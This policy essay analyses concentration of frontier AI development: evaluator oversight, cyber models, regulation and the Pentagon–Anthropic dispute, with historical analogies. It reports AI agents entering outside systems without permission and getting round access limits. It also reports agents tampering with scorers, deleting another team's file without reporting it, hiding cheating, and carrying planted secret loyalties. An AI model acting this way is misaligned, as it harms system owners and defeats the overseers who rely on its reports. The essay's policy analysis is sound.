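Access restrictions concentrate a capability only until someone else develops it. Within weeks of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for "critical cyber defenders". The announcement doesn't show that OpenAI's model was as good, and the UK AI Security Institute's published tests covered the ordinary GPT-5.5, not the Cyber version. But Anthropic was clearly not the only company working on such models, and by late June the government was also worried about OpenAI's next release.

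Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On that rough estimate, other leading developers would reach the same level in about November 2026 if the trend continued. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, so they would follow in about March 2027. Another analysis found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, which would put their arrival between July and September 2027. These dates depend on a steady trend, and progress in 2026 has often been faster.

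Developers of open-weight models can try to leave out dangerous skills. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data, and it published the weights in November. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement.

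The likely reason is that hacking draws on general ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos's strength in security directly to its skill at understanding and changing complex software. A developer can remove examples of attacks, but removing the ability to read code would make the model useless to programmers. The removal doesn't seem to have made Kimi K3.1 Pro uncompetitive. The researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that in early December it led the open-weight models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

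The hacking score shows how fast freely available models are improving. It doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos, because one test cannot measure everything that made Mythos dangerous. Moonshot's safeguards have also failed before, when the British security company Mindgard got an earlier model, Kimi K3, to produce dangerous information on subjects including cyber attacks and biological weapons.

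Competitors may also learn from a restricted developer's models without building everything themselves. In June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material, a practice called distillation. Limiting a model to 200 verified organisations makes distilling that model much harder, but doesn't affect what competitors can learn from the models Anthropic still sells to everyone.

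### Who waits, and what the wait is worth

In the first few months of a restriction, ordinary criminals and ordinary businesses both lack the restricted model. Once an equally good open-weight model appears, the restriction, if still in force, mainly affects people who obey the rules. Criminals can download the open-weight model, and so can businesses, but a business may have reasons not to. Two congressional committees have written to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes software for programmers, to ask how they use Chinese models. A business that handles medical records might also have promised its customers to use only approved suppliers.

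More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defence and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to do the opposite. Both could be right at different times. Publishing a model like Mythos in April would have exposed thousands of unrepaired flaws to attackers, but publishing it after the repairs would mostly help small companies check their own software.

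The value of a delay therefore depends on how defenders use it. Suppose partners have found 10,000 serious flaws and can repair 1,000 a month. If attackers get a similar model after four months, 6,000 flaws remain, while a delay of ten months would leave none. Doubling the rate of repair would leave 2,000 flaws after four months. Extending the delay to eight months at the original rate would leave the same number, but would mean withholding the model for longer. Defenders would also have to deal with new flaws, and a single unrepaired flaw may be enough for an attacker.

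A head start of four to ten months is long enough to repair much of the software at Apple or the Linux Foundation. It may not be enough for a water company whose equipment has run the same program for fifteen years. A small business that writes its own software and has no access to the restricted model benefits least. It gains when a partner repairs a program it uses, but nobody will have checked the code it wrote itself by the time a comparable model reaches attackers.

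Anthropic plans to reduce this gap by extending verified access to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks. This could still give defenders access first while making the first group much larger. The difficulty is that checking whether a company owns the software it wants to examine may take as long for a business with three employees as for one with 30,000, so an AI developer in a hurry has reason to start with the largest companies.

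## Whether a few developers are easier to oversee

The simplest reason for wanting fewer AI developers is that overseeing each one takes skilled people a long time. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). At that rate, five developers would need 30 evaluators and 5,000 would need 30,000. Large developers can also afford to monitor themselves on a scale that few start-ups could. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

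But an overseer that knows a few companies well may come to depend on them. It learns about the technology from them and recruits from the same small group of experts as they do, and its government may want them to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Parliament had a similar problem with the East India Company, whose yearly payments gave the state an interest in the company's profits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

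One evaluator can study several leading developers at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR later looked more closely at Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, after calling it very low in February. It gave this rating because it thinks its models probably couldn't do serious harm covertly, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. If a model were misaligned anyway, the company expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophic outcomes.

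Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

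This was useful oversight because outsiders read evidence the public could not see and disagreed with the company about why it was safe. The disagreement matters more as models improve, since a developer that is safe because its models are weak needs a new safety argument each time it builds a stronger model.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The terms improved when the six evaluators started work in October. Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company used this right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A companion piece, METR's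 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR still reached a conclusion, but the redactions prevent almost everyone else from checking it. Having fewer developers might help a little, because a company with no close competitors has less commercial reason for secrecy, though a government worried about China might still require it.

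Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

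A law could fix the problem of revocable access, but the shortage of independent experts is harder to fix. Concentration may make that shortage worse, because most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a handful of companies. Evaluators also lack an agreed test, which would be a problem even if they had only one company to inspect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

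The best evidence for close access comes from the break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the first scan had missed. The company had overlooked this incident for about seven months, and found it partly because METR was going to look at the records. It searched the 481 million records only after that, and found nothing else as serious.

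All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed this error and played down the idea that its models had bad goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later backed away from the letter. Legislators who had only the letter would have had little basis for disputing it.

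Government evaluators can find problems without relying on the developer. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a security test, affecting real people and organisations. But AISI's own test had made this harm possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time.

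A company that can afford monitoring may still not use it everywhere. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but did not run the filters on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Outsiders learned of this eleven-month gap because the company chose to disclose it in an August report, which is the source for The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

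### Who noticed OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives reason to doubt that large developers can oversee themselves. Its agents entered outside systems without permission several times, including in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

Outsiders found some of the earlier activity. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, examined the public records of a web security service that agents had been using to get around limits on their internet access. Their paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), was published on 23 September. It dates the activity to at least 6 March, two months before any previously reported incident. The researchers link at least some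 of the activity, though not necessarily the part from March, to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. METR's month-long pilot at four developers, including OpenAI, was still under way on 6 March.

In June, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, but did not reach individuals' medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have told the government promptly once it knew (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

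A few days before the apology, OpenAI disclosed incidents involving websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The incidents happened without the company's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents. By 1 October it had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

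The SEC can investigate almost any company listed in America, but it was involved in this affair as the owner of a website, not as a supervisor of AI agents. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not count. A rule requiring developers to report every unauthorised entry by their agents would have helped Australia more than having fewer developers.

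Having only a few developers did help after the agents had entered the systems. Investigators had few plausible suspects, and one company could search its own records and warn more than 100 organisations. If the agents had belonged to 100 small operators, some operators would have kept no records and others might have closed. But a small operator would also have been less likely to run enough agents to enter so many systems.

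### Which developers remain

If a rule leaves only a few developers, it matters greatly which ones remain. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is run five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

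Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

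In a thousand runs like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. A licensing system that excluded the more careful developers could therefore make agents much less trustworthy, even if they were easier to count. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but company size does not explain this, because Google is far larger than either.

Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a regulator that has approved a company still knows little about its next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the developer instead of the model has this weakness unless the developer also has to test each release.

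Gray Swan's work also weakens the case for having few developers. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and it can run the same test on 20 models or 200 without placing anyone inside the companies. Unlike METR's oversight, this kind takes little extra work for each additional developer. But it works only on models that outsiders can use, and developers keep some of their strongest models for internal work.

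A low score doesn't make a developer safe either. OpenAI has the best model in the table and was also responsible for the break-ins earlier in the year. Its newer models may be better behaved, but the test may miss what goes wrong when thousands of agents work together for days. Even at 0.8%, a million runs would produce about 8,000 cases of cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, found that every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report what they had done. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

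### The September pledge and the charge of capture

In September 2026 AI executives signed a White House pledge. A pledge is easier to arrange with a few companies than with thousands, and it puts their promises on record. But courts cannot enforce it as they could a statute, and the executives it is supposed to restrain also negotiate its terms. The White House had also decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders could not easily tell what standard a developer was supposed to meet.

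Anthropic's response drew more criticism. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety rules, complained that after the pledge the company said "you can't do safety from second place". He also criticised a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger in some ways than a competing proposal and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than no bill.

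Amodei replied that the remark and the bill could have been handled better. He defended the company's wider record, including its support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, and that its limits on biological uses of its models cost it money.

In November Amodei proposed binding rules in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

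Sacks's best evidence is the leaked bill, because it shows a leading developer drafting a law that would govern it and limit what the states could do. Anthropic can also afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor could. Once Anthropic has helped write the rules, officials may keep asking it what the rules mean.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the November plan less well. The power to block training would apply to Anthropic's models too, and a compulsory wait would most hurt the developer with the strongest model, often Anthropic, because competitors could use the delay to catch up. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades, is a clearer example of capture. Whether Amodei's plan would also keep out new developers depends on details that an essay can leave open, such as whether a new developer must meet the full requirements before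 it earns any revenue, and whether officials may refuse a developer that passes every test.

Some events in 2026 also suggest that a government can act against a company it needs. The export directive in June took Anthropic's best models offline, even though the government was worried about getting enough of the company's computing power. This shows that the government was willing to act, but not that it used good judgement.

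### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The United States has a single maker of large airliners, Boeing, and a regulator with long experience of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make checks on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down automatically, even on a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development but did not tell the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later published the results of a 2016 survey inside Boeing, in which 39% of the responding employees who made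 checks for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure.

AI evaluators could end up in the same position. A regulator that lets a developer's staff test their own models, because nobody else understands them, will learn of a dangerous change only if those staff report it. But the FAA depended on Boeing because Boeing knew its own aircraft better, and a regulator overseeing ten manufacturers would face a similar knowledge gap with each of them. The FAA's predecessors had begun delegating checks when America still had several large airliner makers. Competition also contributed, since Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators.

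The FAA was slow to ground the 737 MAX, acting three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had already done so. It then kept the aircraft grounded for about 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing. Foreign regulators had less reason to protect an American manufacturer. This suggests that several independent overseers can partly make up for dependence on one company. AISI provided this kind of independent oversight when it tested an American model in Britain.

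### KPMG and the cost of losing one firm

Knowing what a company has done is of limited use if punishing it would hurt too many other people. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of five large international audit firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm collapsed, and tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs, though most of them had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

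That summer prosecutors had strong evidence against KPMG, one of the four large firms that remained. KPMG had sold tax shelters that helped rich clients avoid at least $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors worried that a criminal conviction would destroy KPMG as well and leave only three large firms. Many big companies would have had even fewer to choose from, because a firm cannot audit a client with which it has other close business ties. The government agreed to defer the prosecution, and in return KPMG admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The government later dropped the charge.

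The small number of firms therefore protected KPMG from the harshest penalty, though it was still punished. It is hard to say how much of the prosecutors' caution was due to concentration, because prosecutors also settle with companies in crowded industries to spare employees who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors charged several people connected with the shelters individually, which did not endanger the firm.

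An AI developer could be harder to replace than an auditor if hospitals, banks and ministries had built their work around its agents. But a government can withdraw one model and leave the company in business, as happened in June, when Anthropic's customers went back to Claude Opus 4.8. The penalties a regulator can credibly threaten fall between a small fine and the destruction of the company. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is too small to worry OpenAI, and closing OpenAI would harm everyone who relies on it. Amodei proposes a power to stop a developer's next training run, which would hurt the company a great deal while barely affecting its existing customers.

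## Whether power held by few is abused

Whoever holds a powerful capability may use it against the people who depend on them. States provide the longest record of this. Weber and Thomson described how states took force out of private hands, and some states then used it to kill their own citizens in enormous numbers.

### Homicide and the growth of states

The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates of European homicide from coroners' rolls, court records and, for later periods, national statistics. These figures from his *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) give killings per 100,000 people per year:

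| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | 47 | 56 |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 47 |
| 17th century | 5 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 18th century | 1.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 19th century | 1.7 | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| 1950–1994 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The medieval homicide figures are rough, because most come from single towns whose populations historians have to guess. Some of the victims would survive their wounds today, but better medicine cannot explain most of the decline. England's homicide rate had already fallen by more than 90% by the eighteenth century, when surgeons could do little for stab wounds.

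In the best-known explanation, the sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people learned to control their tempers as kings disarmed the nobility and royal courts replaced private revenge. The timing fits only in part. London had no professional police force until 1829, when most of the English decline was over. Italian states had courts, officials and armed police in the sixteenth century, yet Italians killed one another more than six times as often as the English did. Eisner concluded that more coercion does not by itself reduce killing. In *American Homicide* (2009), the historian Randolph Roth found that killings among unrelated adults in America rose and fell with people's trust in their government. People who expect a fair hearing in court have less reason to settle quarrels violently. The monopoly on force therefore probably explains some of the decline, but mainly where people were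 willing to use the state's courts.

### How many people governments killed

The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle. He counted deaths from massacres, executions, labour camps and some famines. He later raised the total for the whole century to 262 million, mostly by including China's famine of 1958–62 and many more deaths under colonial rule.

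Other scholars think some of these numbers are far too high. Rummel worked from published estimates, many from before the Soviet archives opened, and attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use work based on the archives, estimated in 2011 that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Much of the gap is in the estimates of camp deaths, which Soviet records put at fewer than 2 million. The records are probably incomplete, since camps sometimes released prisoners who were about to die. Snyder's estimate that Nazi Germany killed about 11 million noncombatants is close to older estimates.

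Even the lower numbers are comparable to the number of lives saved by Europe's fall in homicide. If 500 million people, roughly Europe's population in the mid-twentieth century, had a homicide rate of 30 per 100,000 instead of 1, they would suffer 145,000 more killings a year, or 14.5 million over a century. By Snyder's count, Hitler's and Stalin's governments killed 17 to 20 million noncombatants in about 25 years. This comparison also overstates the state's benefit, because it credits the monopoly on force with the entire fall in homicide.

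Sweden's government also had a monopoly on force, but it did not commit mass killings. In Rummel's original figures, totalitarian governments account for 138 million of the 169 million deaths and democracies for about 2 million, most of them foreigners killed in wars. The political scientist Barbara Harff found a similar pattern in 2003 without relying on death tolls. She examined 126 civil wars, revolutions and collapses of government since 1955, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Such killing was about three and a half times as likely under an autocracy as under a democracy.

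Elections and courts mostly protect the people who can use them. Some of the colonial deaths that Rummel later added to his count occurred under governments that answered to voters at home but not to the people they ruled abroad. A frontier developer that obeys American courts might likewise be well restrained in how it treats Americans but much less so in how it treats everyone else.

### Militias and deniable violence

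Some governments prefer not to monopolise force. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell, in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, counted 218 officially unacknowledged links between governments and militias in more than 60 countries between 1981 and 2007. Militias are cheap and often know the area, which helps in a civil war. But 42% of the annual observations with such a link came from outside armed conflict, so military need cannot fully explain these links.

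Carey and colleagues argue that governments also use militias to avoid blame. To hold a government responsible for violence, people must know it was involved and be able to punish it, for example by voting it out or cutting off aid. Everybody knows whom soldiers work for when they shoot protesters, but if an unofficial gang does it, ministers can say they don't control the gang. The denial only needs to create enough doubt to make punishment difficult.

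This suggests that weak democracies should be especially likely to use militias. Their leaders have reason to fear voters and foreign donors, but their press and courts may be too weak to expose the link. A strong autocracy has less to fear and can send the army. Carey and colleagues tested the idea on 3,270 annual observations of countries, accounting for riots, guerrilla attacks, war, income and population. The odds of an informal link were about 70% higher in weak democracies than in weak autocracies. Aid from democracies made a link more likely, while aid from autocracies made it less likely. This contrast suggests that governments worried about donors' disapproval, and that money alone did not lead them to use militias.

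Disorder mattered more, since armed conflict roughly tripled the odds of a link. The estimates for strong democracies and strong autocracies were too imprecise to distinguish them from weak autocracies, so the evidence supports only part of the prediction. Researchers can also count only the links someone has discovered, and autocracies with few reporters may have hidden theirs best.

Earlier work by Mitchell, Carey and Butler found that the presence of militias increases the risk of repression by the state, so militias don't simply replace violence by regular forces. Militias tend to attract violent people and give them little training or discipline. In 2011 the Syrian government recruited a militia from its prisons, partly so that the militia would take the blame for atrocities, and the army continued to commit atrocities as well.

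Delegation often postpones punishment, but may not prevent it. Carey and colleagues give the example of Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, Serbian security officials who had supported militias in the Yugoslav wars. A United Nations tribunal acquitted them in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that they planned or ordered the militias' crimes. Appeal judges later ordered a new trial, which ended in convictions in 2021. In 2023, 28 years after the war in Bosnia ended, judges increased both sentences to 15 years.

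An official could use an AI agent in the same way, giving it a vague goal and later blaming the software for how it pursued that goal. Logs of the agent's instructions would make this excuse harder to defend, provided the official could not delete them and a court could order their release. But if the official's government ran the only such system, it would also control the logs.

A delegate can outgrow the government that created it. *Delegation, Sponsorship, and Autonomy* (Thaler, 2021) classifies armed groups by how much support they receive from a state, whether they pursue its aims, and how powerful they are relative to the state. Rhodesia's intelligence service set up Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique. Renamo later won its own supporters, became a political party after the civil war, and fought again from 2012 to 2014. Thaler therefore doubts that delegation always gives a state command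 over its delegate. The East India Company is an older example.

### Rival armed forces

If one powerful holder is dangerous, dividing the power among several might be safer. The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested a version of this idea in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Many rulers set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command, a practice called counterbalancing. De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this. Plotters who control the army still have to defeat these other forces, and officers who are unsure which side will win have reason to stay out.

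The same practice can provoke a coup. Regular officers resent a new force that takes their money and status, and they may decide to act before it becomes too strong. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah gave his guard regiment better equipment than the army had. Army officers overthrew him in 1966 and named the regiment among their grievances. De Bruin also found that coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced their armies were more likely to grow into civil wars, because a second armed force can keep fighting after the capital has fallen.

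Sudan went through much of this sequence. Its government armed the Janjaweed militias and denied responsibility for the atrocities they committed in Darfur. President Omar al-Bashir later turned many of the fighters into an official force, which also served as a counterweight to the army. The army and that force removed him together in 2019, then went to war with each other in 2023. The fighting has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

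De Bruin's findings support dividing control of AI to guard against a sudden seizure of power. If a president's agents came from one company and the army's from another, a hidden loyalty in either company's models would not be enough to take over the country. The findings also give reason to worry about the period when a new rival appears, because a developer that expected the government to build a competing system might use its lead while it still had one. However, AI companies have no soldiers, so the comparison fits rival military systems much better than rival chatbots. It also offers little evidence about everyday abuse, since rulers choose counterweights to protect themselves, and a president with three loyal security forces can use all of them to repress citizens.

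### What restrains the holder

Whether a state abuses its monopoly on force seems to depend mainly on who can stop it. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong studied repression from 1976 to 1996 and found that torture and political killing fell only when a country was close to fully democratic. In 2014, Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones compared many possible predictors of repression and found that independent courts were among the better ones.

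These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A ruler who plans to arrest the opposition has good reason to dismiss the judges first, so weak courts may sometimes be a result of repression. Still, a judge the ruler cannot dismiss is an obstacle to most kinds of abuse, whatever made the judge independent.

The threshold that Davenport and Armstrong found is relevant to AI because most oversight of developers is partial. An evaluator that can read a company's internal records but can lose its access at any time resembles a court that the ruler can dismiss. The research on militias suggests that weak oversight may change the form of abuse without reducing it, because a holder of power that fears embarrassment learns to hide its involvement. Effective restraint needs an outsider who can find out what the holder is doing and impose a penalty that the holder cannot cancel.

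In AI, the two groups whose power needs restraining are governments and companies. In 2026, each accused the other of claiming too much power.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

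In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth warned that if Amodei refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable.

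At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

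The only detailed justification was a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures within weeks and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter Claude or switch it off once the military had installed it. The government conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had been so critical of it in the press.

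Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond before they acted. The law Hegseth cited covers sabotage by an adversary, and in her view Anthropic did not fit that description. She also noted that the government had continued to discuss using Mythos in sensitive work, which would make little sense if it feared sabotage. Her ruling struck down the designation under that law, the ban on federal use and the ban on dealings with contractors. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

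The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority called the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the contract allowed, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government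 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The two judges were partly concerned with different risks. Lin's evidence shows that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model the military already has, whereas Katsas worried about how the company might design a model. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Those tests may not be enough, since researchers who planted secret loyalties in models found that outside testing mostly failed to detect them, but the same is true of models from OpenAI or Google. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who voted with Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. That opacity is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, but a weak reason to exclude one supplier that had openly stated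 what it would not do.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had already reported that the Pentagon was close to finishing its move away from Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent reported in October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

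The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The courts did restrain the government. Without Lin's order, every defence contractor might have had to stop doing business with Anthropic, which told the court it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But the D.C. Circuit was most reluctant to intervene on military matters during a war, which is when a government's power is most dangerous. Anthropic could also afford to fight in two courts at once, while a start-up with one government contract would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

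### Whether the company or the law should set limits

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, defended Anthropic in March on private property grounds. He argued that the Pentagon may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, but may not try to ruin the seller for refusing to change them. Otherwise, he said, every business would own its property only as long as officials approved of how it was used. Ball also joined the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which argues more narrowly that Congress defined supply-chain risk in technical terms and preferred reducing such risks to banning suppliers.

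The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. It answers that a company may decline the government's business but may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Ben Thompson similarly holds that such decisions belong to Congress and the president. The best example of the problem came from Michael, who told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. No general would want to wait for a company's permission during a missile attack. Otherwise, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its terms of use.

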